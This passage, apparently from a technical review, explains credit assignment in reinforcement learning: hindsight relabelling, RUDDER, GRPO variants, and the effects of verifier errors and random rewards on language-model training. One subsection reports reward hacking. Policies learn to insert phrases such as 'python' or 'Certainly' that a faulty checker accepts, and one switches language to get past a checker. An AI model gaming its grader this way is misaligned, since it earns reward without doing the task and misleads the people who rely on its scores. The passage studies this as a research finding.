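3. The program stores the same steps again under a goal that the episode did reach, such as the place where the box ended up, and recalculates the rewards for that goal.
4. The learner trains on a random mixture of original and relabelled steps.

This works because the goal affects what the policy does but not how the world responds. The learner has to use an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose.

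Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested HER on a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting pattern into a random target pattern. The reward is −1 at every step until the patterns match, so faster solutions get a higher total reward. DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, could solve the task with up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible patterns. Adding HER let it solve the task with 50 bits, which have over a thousand trillion patterns.

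They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a target out of reach, and to pick up a box and hold it in the air. DDPG, an algorithm for continuous movements, solved none of these tasks on its own but nearly always succeeded with HER. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations, the usual aid to exploration, helped DDPG only a little, and only with sliding. When the reward was a simple function of distance, DDPG failed at all three tasks, with or without HER.

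To make the lifting task easier to learn, the researchers started half of its training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. On a real robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with small random errors in the observations.

HER picks other goals that the recorded actions achieved and relies on the network to generalize from them, rather than strengthening the link between actions and the original goal. Suppose the policy in the ten-choice task receives the rewarded sequence as an input, and this sequence changes each episode. Every random episode then shows how to produce some sequence, and the same rule, copying the input, works for all 1,024. But if the rewarded sequence is secret, HER is useless, because practice at producing other sequences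 doesn't reveal the right one.

The benefit also depends on how rare success is. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) applied hindsight to policy gradients on a similar bit-flipping task. With 8 bits, ordinary policy gradients also learned excellent policies. One version with hindsight learned them more than 400 batches sooner but then became worse. With 16 bits, where chance successes are much rarer, hindsight made learning stable and efficient.

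HER is still in use, and *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) calls it the canonical technique for sparse rewards. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (Vazaios et al., 2025) combined it with the kind of search that the game-playing program AlphaZero uses. The number of relabelled samples had the strongest effect on performance. With too few, the agent struggled to learn, and with too many it forgot earlier experience and became unstable. Andrychowicz and colleagues had also seen performance drop when they added more than eight relabelled copies of each step.

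Newer versions use goals stated in words, which are harder to relabel. A program can read off where a box ended up, but identifying which instruction a robot accidentally carried out takes judgment. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model that processes both images and text to make this judgment. *AgentHER* (2026) relabels the failed runs of language-model agents, and accepts a new goal only if two separate language models are confident that the run achieved it. If the models judge wrongly, the agent is rewarded in training for a goal it did not achieve.

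### Return redistribution

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, tackle delay instead. They divide the final reward among the steps that changed its likelihood:

1. An LSTM, the kind of recurrent network in the soup experiments, reads complete episodes and learns to predict the final return after every step.
2. The new reward for each step is the change in the prediction since the step before.
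3. A correction at the end makes up for any error in the prediction, so that the total still equals the original return.
4. The policy trains on the new rewards while the LSTM continues to learn from new episodes.

The intermediate predictions cancel when the rewards are added up, as the potentials do in shaping, so the best policies stay the same. Shaping keeps the original reward at the end of the episode, whereas RUDDER replaces it. If the predictions are perfect, the expected total of later rewards is zero after every step, so the learner can judge an action by its immediate reward alone. Each action's advantage stays the same.

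In the ten-choice example, under a random policy, a right first choice brings the chance of reward to 1/512, and each further right choice doubles it. In a successful episode, perfect redistribution assigns 1/512 to the first choice, another 1/512 to the second, 1/256 to the third and so on, up to 1/2 for the tenth. A wrong first choice gets 0. The difference between a right and a wrong first choice is still 1/512, but it now appears immediately and doesn't depend on how the later choices turn out in that episode. Once the policy gets each later choice right 95% of the time, a right first choice gets 0.63 and a wrong one still gets 0.

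RUDDER can remove the delay completely without tightening the contingency. Its LSTM also can't learn to predict success until it has been trained on some successful episodes, and a random policy succeeds once in 1,024 episodes. Both points agree with the classification by Pignatelli and colleagues, which lists RUDDER as a remedy for delay and HER as a remedy for lack of influence.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on artificial tasks in which delay was the main difficulty. In one, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid and only the first two matter. Moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end, while anything else earns 50 immediately. RUDDER learned to move up and then right much faster than standard methods and potential-based shaping did, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

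They also added RUDDER to PPO and compared it with PPO alone on 52 Atari games. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and reached a higher final score on 29. These results are less impressive than those on the artificial tasks. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 32 to 20 about one time in eight, and one at least as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time. The gains were largest on games with long delays, such as *Bowling*, but the researchers had picked four such games for a closer look. They warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards come promptly, that it has trouble with very long episodes, and that errors in its predictions can create misleading rewards.

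*Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) continues a line of methods that fit a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the episode's return. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) adapt RUDDER to language models that reason at length before they answer. They replace the LSTM with the language model itself, measuring the probability it assigns to a known correct answer and solution after each segment of its reasoning.

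Much of the recent work on credit assignment concerns language-model agents, which may take dozens of actions and receive only one reward, at the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) lists 56 new methods for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026, 31 of them wholly or partly for agents. Zhang describes runs of 10 to more than 100 turns. If every action in a failed run gets the same credit, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

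*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole run with credit for each step, weighting the two according to the probability the model assigned to its response. It reports the highest average success rates of the methods compared on a household task and a shopping task. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the outcome of a run to re-estimate the value of each step afterward.

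### A ratio schedule that gets easier

With the other nine choices held fixed, the chance of reward is proportional to how often the first choice is right, just as reward is proportional to responding on a ratio schedule. Right first choices are rewarded on a VR 512 schedule if the policy is random, and on a schedule of about VR 1.6 if it gets each later choice right 95% of the time. The ratio falls as the policy improves, although the designer's rule stays the same.

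When all ten choices improve together, reward rises faster than on a ratio schedule. Raising the success rate on each choice from 50% to 55% multiplies the reward by about 2.6, and reward keeps rising with further improvement until the policy nearly always succeeds. The rule for a sparse end-of-episode reward is therefore ratio-like, although acting faster may not bring more reward. Early in training, however, when success requires many right choices in a row, reward depends so weakly on the learner's choices that the learner can hardly detect the connection.

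## Verifiable outcome rewards for language models

A language model solving a mathematics problem, like the learner with ten choices, makes a series of choices and gets one reward at the end. The main difference is that the model has already learned from a great deal of text, so it may solve a problem in a quarter of its attempts, whereas a random policy finds the rewarded sequence once in 1,024 tries. This is why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can work on tasks far longer than ten choices.

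### One update, step by step

*Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model reasons in writing and puts its final answer in a box. The verifier, here a few lines of code, gives a reward of 1 if the number in the box is 77 and 0 otherwise. In programming tasks, the model's code often earns 1 only if it passes all the tests, though some developers give partial credit for each test passed.

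Most systems of this kind use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or one of its variants. An update on one prompt has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the prompt, typically 8 or 16.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
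4. The program makes a policy gradient update, using this advantage for every token in the answer. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model writes one at a time.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. As with the thermostat, adding a bonus of 100 to every answer's reward would not change the advantages. Because the program also divides by the standard deviation, they would also be the same if wrong answers earned −1 instead of 0.

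The group's average replaces the critic that PPO uses. For language models, the critic is usually about as large as the policy, so omitting it saves a lot of memory and computation. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. *DAPO* (2025), from a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this limit especially restricts rare tokens. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update. The team raised the upper limit to 28% so that the policy would keep trying unusual tokens.

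### Groups in which every answer agrees

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing from that group. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, this happens with probability

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

for a group of eight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. The table shows how often they occur for several group sizes.

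| Chance of solving the problem | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0% |

When all the sampled answers in a group earn the same reward, the group gives no training signal, even though reward still depends on the answer. On a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, a right answer would still earn 1, but the group usually contains no right answer to compare with the wrong ones. Losing the signal matters much more at 1% than at 99%, where the policy has almost nothing left to learn.

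Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and with groups of 64, 17% would still give none. The model never solved 4% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, so larger groups would not have helped with these.

*DAPO* deals with silent groups by discarding them and sampling new prompts until the batch is full. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30 on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. Four other changes brought the score to 42, and filtering out silent groups raised it to 50, the largest gain from any one change. *DAPO* added filtering last, so filtering alone might have raised the score by more or less than 8 points.

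Filtering prevents updates on partly empty batches, but the policy learns nothing from the discarded prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes filtering for this reason. When every prompt has the same group size, the filter mostly removes very hard and very easy problems, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead samples more answers for harder prompts. Bay and Yearick's calculations indicate how many more this might take. To achieve 95% of the average update that a very large group would give, a problem that the policy solves half the time needs a group of 11, while one that it solves 5% of the time needs a group of 69.

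### Dividing by the standard deviation

When nearly all the answers agree, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it enlarges the advantages. A single right answer among eight gets +2.65, compared with +1 in a group that splits evenly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

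Bay and Yearick worked out what the division does to a whole update. If k of G answers are right, GRPO's update for that prompt is exactly

σ × (average slope of the right answers − average slope of the wrong answers)

where σ = √(k(G − k))/G is the standard deviation of the rewards and the slopes are those of the policy gradient. Dr. GRPO has σ² in place of σ, which makes its update equal to the covariance between reward and slope within the group. It therefore follows the policy gradient in its covariance form, and GRPO divides that covariance by the standard deviation of the reward. For a group of eight:

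| Right answers | Advantage if right (GRPO) | Advantage if wrong (GRPO) | Size of update, GRPO (σ) | Size of update, Dr. GRPO (σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Both methods make their largest updates when a group splits evenly between right and wrong answers, although individual advantages are largest in lopsided groups. Under GRPO, a group with one right answer produces an update 66% as large as an evenly split group does, compared with 44% under Dr. GRPO.

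The bias is modest at ordinary group sizes. With very large groups, problems that the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would account for 24.7% of GRPO's updates on Big-Math and 13.9% of Dr. GRPO's. In a simulation with groups of eight, Bay and Yearick measured 17.0% for GRPO and 14.3% for Dr. GRPO. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. That simulation used 6,000 separate one-parameter policies instead of a language model. Dr. GRPO's updates are at most half the size of GRPO's at the same learning rate, which may partly explain its lower success rate.

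### Rare correct answers

A verifier gives every right answer the same reward, but a small group may contain only the most common kind. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often the policy learns from a group that lacks some rarer kind of right answer. Let μ be the chance that an answer is right, τ the chance that it is right and of the rare kind, and N the group size. The probability is

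(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the group has no rare right answers. The other two subtract the chances that all the answers are right in the common way or all are wrong, since such groups give no learning signal. If half of the answers are right and a tenth of those use an unusual method, μ is 0.5 and τ is 0.05. The probability is then 45% for a group of two, 71% for four, 66% for eight and 19% for 32. It is lower for very small groups because they often give no learning signal, and for large ones because they usually include the unusual method.

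When the policy learns from a group of answers that doesn't include the unusual method, the common right answers become more likely, possibly at the expense of unusual ones that would also have earned the full reward. Plyusov and colleagues looked for this effect by training Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in 256 attempts |
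|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

With groups of eight, training more than tripled the success rate on a single attempt, but the model became less likely than before training to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts. The dip at medium group sizes fits the formula. However, Plyusov and colleagues also saw repeated attempts become less successful in a maze task that accepted only one path per maze. The formula can't be the whole explanation, because that task had no rarer correct answers to lose.

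F-GRPO, their remedy, multiplies all the advantages in a group by (1 − k/N)^γ, where k is the number of right answers among the group's N answers and γ (a setting here, not the discount factor) is usually 0.5. This reduces the advantages by 13% when two of eight answers are right and by 65% when seven are. F-GRPO improved the result for 256 attempts with all three models and all three training methods they tried, but for Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO, the improvement only returned the result to about its level before training. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead increases the advantage of rare right answers to hard prompts.

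### One bit for thousands of tokens

If the verifier makes no mistakes, a right answer always earns 1 and a wrong one never does, so ΔP between correctness and reward is 1, the tightest contingency possible. Real verifiers do make mistakes, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) documents. The policy also affects correctness only through the tokens it generates, and the link between a single token and reward is far weaker.

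According to Zhang, an answer to a simple word problem takes about 500 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from AIME 2025. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when the policy succeeds half the time. The measure that Arumugam and colleagues use, I(A;Z|S), fits this case well because the situation S is the prompt and the text so far. The total information about all the tokens in an answer can't exceed the one bit in the reward, so the reward for a 23,000-token answer carries an average of at most about 43 millionths of a bit about each token. That is about a ninth of what 100 steps of reward provided about one press on the ratio schedule, but roughly ten times the figure for the interval schedule.

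Tokens can differ greatly in their effect on the reward, which the average doesn't show. In the problem about primes, a model that forgets to list 2 will probably answer 75, so that token nearly decides the reward. Whether the model begins with "The prime numbers are" or "Let's list the primes" hardly affects it. Within a response, GRPO gives the opening words and the token for 2 the same advantage.

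The resulting errors tend to cancel, so this does less harm than it might seem. If all eight answers begin with the same words, those words get +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which adds up to zero. But a phrase that occurs by chance in both right answers and only one of the wrong ones becomes more likely even though it didn't help. Only more samples can average this out. If one wording raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 52%, it takes about 5,000 answers with each wording before the expected difference is twice its standard error. For a choice that raises the chance from 30% to 80%, six answers of each kind are enough.

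In its original form, GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 then contributes −0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but −0.000058 if it has 10,000. Each token is therefore penalized less in a long wrong answer and reinforced more in a short right one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which also drops this division, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO they did not, and wrong answers were much shorter. Developers had often taken increasing answer length as a sign that a model was learning to reason, but part of the increase may have come from dividing by length.

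The size of the effect varies. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to simple word problems had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers had stayed at 212. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that with one small model, wrong answers became much longer than right ones and training was unstable. Training was stable with another model that had already learned to reason at length and whose answers varied less in length. *DAPO* instead averages over all the tokens in a batch, which gives long answers more total weight. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) argues that two actions that deserve equal credit can then affect training very differently, just because one took more words.

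### Credit for steps and turns

A process reward scores the reasoning steps as well as the final answer. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version for GRPO in which a second model scores each step. The program normalizes the scores, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. If three steps have normalized scores of +1, +0.5 and −2, their tokens get advantages of −0.5, −1.5 and −2 respectively. Training still penalizes the sound first step, but much less than the faulty last one.

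Answers with more steps also get a higher sum whenever the steps score above average, which is a milder form of the problem in the bicycle example. The scoring model can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rephrasing the responses removed 43% of the reward gained by training against such a model, so a large part of the gain came from wording.

Credit is harder to assign when a model uses tools, because it works in turns. In each turn, it writes some text, calls a tool such as a search engine and reads the result. Zhang mentions a software-engineering set-up in which agents took about 64 turns per task. If each run gets one reward of 0 or 1, that reward carries at most 1 bit of information, or about 0.016 bits per turn on average.

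Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give credit for individual turns without training a model to score them. After each tool call, they give the transcript so far to a frozen copy of the starting model. They measure the gap between the copy's prediction and the known correct answer as the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. The credit for a turn is the logarithm of the ratio of the gap before the turn to the gap after it.

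Suppose a search agent starts with a gap of 4. Its first search reduces the gap to 2, its second changes nothing, opening a page reduces the gap to 1, and a misleading page raises it to 3. The four credits are 0.69, 0, 0.69 and −1.10, which add up to 0.29, the logarithm of 4/3. Any other route from 4 to 3 would give the same total because the steps in between cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so the agent can't collect extra credit by repeating searches.

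Tao and colleagues average each turn's credit with the credits of the next few turns, because a search may only list a link, and the answer becomes easier to predict when the agent opens it. They also add the ordinary GRPO advantage for the final answer, and accept that the cancellation is then no longer exact. A group in which every run fails can now contribute to training, because its turns still receive different credits.

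On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents, training with TRACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4 to 42.6. The lower scores are from before this training, so the gains reflect both the final reward and the credit for turns.

Other methods score individual turns or even single words. *ToolVerse* (2026) uses a rule to compare the tool calls in each turn with the required ones, and a missing or mismatched call earns zero for that turn. In an example from *VETTA* (2026), an agent in a simulated household has to look at a book under a desk lamp. The turns in which it goes to the desk, picks up the book and switches on the lamp get advantages of 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88. A further correction raises the advantage of the word for the lamp in the last action from 1.88 to about 2.30. Ordinary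 GRPO would have given every token in the run the same advantage.

It is hard to tell whether such methods credit the right turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that evaluations still mostly measure whether whole runs succeed. A higher success rate shows that the new signal helped, but the signal could help even if much of the credit went to the wrong turns.

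### Length penalties and token budgets

Trainers normally set a maximum number of tokens and cut off any answer that reaches it. A cut-off answer rarely contains a final result, so the verifier marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound. *DAPO* describes this as noise in the reward and reports that the AIME score rose from 30 to 36 when cut-off answers were left out of the updates. Gupta and Joshi report that leaving them out helps when the token limit is low but not when it is high.

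*DAPO* later added a gradual length penalty, which raised the score from 38 to 41. The first 16,384 tokens carry no penalty, and each token after that subtracts 1/4,096 of a point, up to the limit of 20,480 tokens. A right answer normally earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. A right answer of 20,480 tokens earns 0, which is still more than a short wrong answer earns.

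Under this rule, the length of the model's output directly affects reward only beyond the penalty-free allowance. Within the allowance, writing more raises the expected reward if it makes the answer more likely to be right. Beyond it, another 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by about 0.24 points. Since a right answer earns two points more than a wrong one, those tokens have to raise the chance of success by about 12 percentage points to offset the penalty. None of the animal schedules in this comparison, including interval schedules, reduces the reward for extra responses.

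GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also magnify small length penalties. Suppose all eight answers are right, but one exceeds the free allowance by 410 tokens and loses 0.1 points. The standard deviation is only 0.033, so the long answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer among seven right ones. Dr. GRPO would give it about −0.09. *DAPO* avoids the problem by discarding groups in which all the answers are right, whatever their lengths. Partial credit for passing some of the tests has a similar effect on programming tasks. It creates differences between programs that would otherwise all earn 0, and the division magnifies even small differences.

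### A ratio schedule for answers

If an answer counts as a response, RLVR without length penalties is the closest of the designs discussed so far to a ratio schedule. A policy that is right a quarter of the time gets one reward per four answers on average, as on a VR 4 schedule, and no reward builds up while it waits. Each right answer earns one point, so the average reward per answer rises in proportion to the success rate until the policy is always right, whereas on an interval schedule reward flattens as it approaches its ceiling.

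Learning in GRPO depends on the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers, which is at least 2 in any group with both. Looking only at right answers may suggest saturation, because a right answer's advantage falls from +2.65 when it is the only one in a group of eight to +0.38 when there are six others.

Reward depends only weakly on any single token, because most tokens have little influence on whether the answer is right, and the rest of the answer adds noise to the reward of the few that do. Saturation and free reward are not the cause, and delay does little harm by itself, since the usual set-up doesn't discount later rewards.

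## Grading errors and random rewards

Verifiers make two kinds of mistake, and both make reward depend less on correctness. A false negative is a right answer that earns nothing, for example because the model wrote 1/2 and the answer key has 0.5. A false positive is a wrong answer that earns a reward, such as a faulty program that passes an incomplete set of tests.

### Measuring a verifier's mistakes

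Let ρ⁻ be the chance that the verifier rejects a right answer, and ρ⁺ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong answer earns ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that tosses a coin and −1 for one that is always wrong. J has the same form as ΔP, with a right answer in place of the action and a wrong answer in place of its absence, though researchers who study verifiers don't seem to have made this comparison.

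Gupta and Joshi collected error rates from many audits. On MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, one rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, giving a J of about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives, giving a J of about 0.50.

If the policy is right with probability p, its average reward per answer is ρ⁺ + Jp. The table applies this to four verifiers.

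| Verifier | J | Average reward, 25% right | Average reward, 50% right | Elasticity at 25% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Rejects 70% of right answers | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Accepts 70% of wrong answers | 0.3 | 0.775 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

When a verifier's only errors are false negatives, the ratio schedule becomes leaner. The second verifier rewards one right answer in 3.3 on average, but a policy that doubles its success rate still doubles its reward. False positives give free reward for wrong answers, which reduces what the policy gains by being right. Free food likewise reduces what an animal gains by pressing a lever if the food comes only when the animal isn't pressing.

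Neither kind of grading error makes reward level off as it does under an interval schedule. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one adds J to the expected total reward, whether the policy is right 10% or 90% of the time.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes ρ⁺ and leaves a learning signal J times as strong as before. Gupta and Joshi point out that this scaling is exact only if the advantages aren't adjusted further. GRPO also divides them by the standard deviation of the rewards, which grading errors change too.

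### Slower, stopped or reversed

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random grading errors do to GRPO. In their simplest model, a policy that solves a problem with probability p improves at a rate proportional to

(J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. J/σ is the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers in a very large group. Only J can be negative, so its sign sets the direction. When J is above 0, the policy improves until it is always right. At 0 it has no tendency to improve or decline, and below 0 it gets worse until it is always wrong. They conclude that as long as J is positive, errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

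They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changing some of the unit-test verdicts. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates, with groups of eight answers. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
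| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The order is as predicted, but the collapse at −0.1 is larger than the formula predicts. The policy should decline more slowly at −0.1 than it improves at 0.3, yet it lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer answers, which earn nothing if they reach the token limit. That would add false negatives and lower J further.

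The runs were also too short to show that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training. Many trainers add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. With this penalty, the theory predicts that noisy training won't catch up, because the policy settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J moves that point closer to the start.

At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues relate this to their result for late training, where the error rate falls in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives and 1/t if there are some. But the decline is faster without false negatives, so this result implies that false negatives do more damage, the opposite of the finding at a J of 0.3.

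The early part of training gives a better explanation. For a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, with groups of eight, the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is 2.26 with a perfect verifier, 0.75 with 70% false negatives, and 0.60 with 70% false positives. The false positives also create a lot of random variation, with 91% of groups containing both rewarded and unrewarded answers, mostly because of luck, compared with 27% under the false negatives. For a problem the model solves 87.2% of the time, the figures for the two kinds of error are swapped. The model in this experiment never got near that level on average, so the extra harm from false positives may be specific to hard problems.

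### Same J, different outcomes

A model can still learn when many of its rewards are randomly wrong. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, so wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers earned 0. Over all the questions, J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. When the rewards for half of the questions were reversed, J was 0 and the model did not learn.

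In the same study, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the grading was reversed on 30% of the questions. J was 0.4, for which the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. The formula accounts for only one property of the model, its current success rate, and this result suggests that others matter too.

The distribution of errors also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run. Reversing only 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, although J was higher. Silent groups may explain the difference. If all eight answers are right and the verifier reverses the whole group, every reward is 0 and the policy still learns nothing from it. If the verifier instead reverses each answer with a 10% chance, 57% of such groups contain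 at least one error. When only one answer is rejected, it gets an advantage of −2.65 even though it is right.

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses from independent errors, of 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri's team trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty and without GRPO's usual limit on each token's change. In a short test, restoring that limit raised the result with noisy rewards by about 6 points, so part of the loss probably came from the training settings.

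### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

J is defined for fixed error rates, but a policy can change them. Suppose an otherwise accurate checker accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and the policy uses the phrase in 2% of its answers, right or wrong. Then ρ⁺ is 0.02 and J is 0.98, which looks almost perfect. If the policy is right a quarter of the time, an answer with the phrase always earns 1, and an answer without it earns 0.25 on average. Training therefore makes the phrase more common. Once the phrase is in every answer, the checker accepts everything, so ρ⁺ is 1 and J is 0.

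When a grader gives false positives at random, nothing the policy does makes that reward more likely. If the false positives depend on a phrase, using the phrase is rewarded on a ratio schedule, so the policy earns more by using it more often. The bonus for approaching the goal rewarded the bicycle's circles in the same way. More training averages out the random errors but strengthens the habit of using the phrase.

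Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tested grading errors in arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", the policy solved only 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When the checker accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", the policy solved 64.3%. Another trigger worked only half the time, and the policy didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how much extra reward a trigger earned and how often the policy already produced it, since training can't reinforce a phrase that the policy never writes.

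False negatives can shape behaviour too. In the same study, a policy learned to answer in Chinese to get past a checker that rejected answers in English. Because the policy was still solving the problems, this is much less harmful than a false positive that rewards giving up on them.

### Training with a coin toss

When a coin flip decides each reward, J is 0. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that such a reward carries no information about whether an answer is correct, regardless of what happened earlier in training. Yet Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from true rewards. Gupta and Joshi add that the Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held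 after the model's release.

When a coin toss decides each reward, the rewards in a group of eight differ 99% of the time, so almost every group still changes the policy. To a first approximation these changes average zero, so a reliable gain requires something else to give them a direction. Researchers have proposed GRPO's clipping, memorized test answers and the strength of the model as possible explanations.

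**Clipping** is GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, and it restricts rare tokens more than common ones. Shao and colleagues argued that this favours the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a code-like style, which works well for it, and clipping could strengthen that habit even when rewards are random.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model on coin-toss rewards with and without clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without it often improved, while runs with it sometimes declined. Without clipping, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but training then became unstable and its accuracy dropped sharply.

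Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the gains without clipping, because the ordinary part averages about zero under random rewards, and a small but consistent correction could matter more over many updates. The gains without clipping show that clipping isn't necessary, though it may still contribute in some runs.

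**Contamination** means that the model has already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.60% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.80%. Random updates might then help Qwen recall answers it already has.

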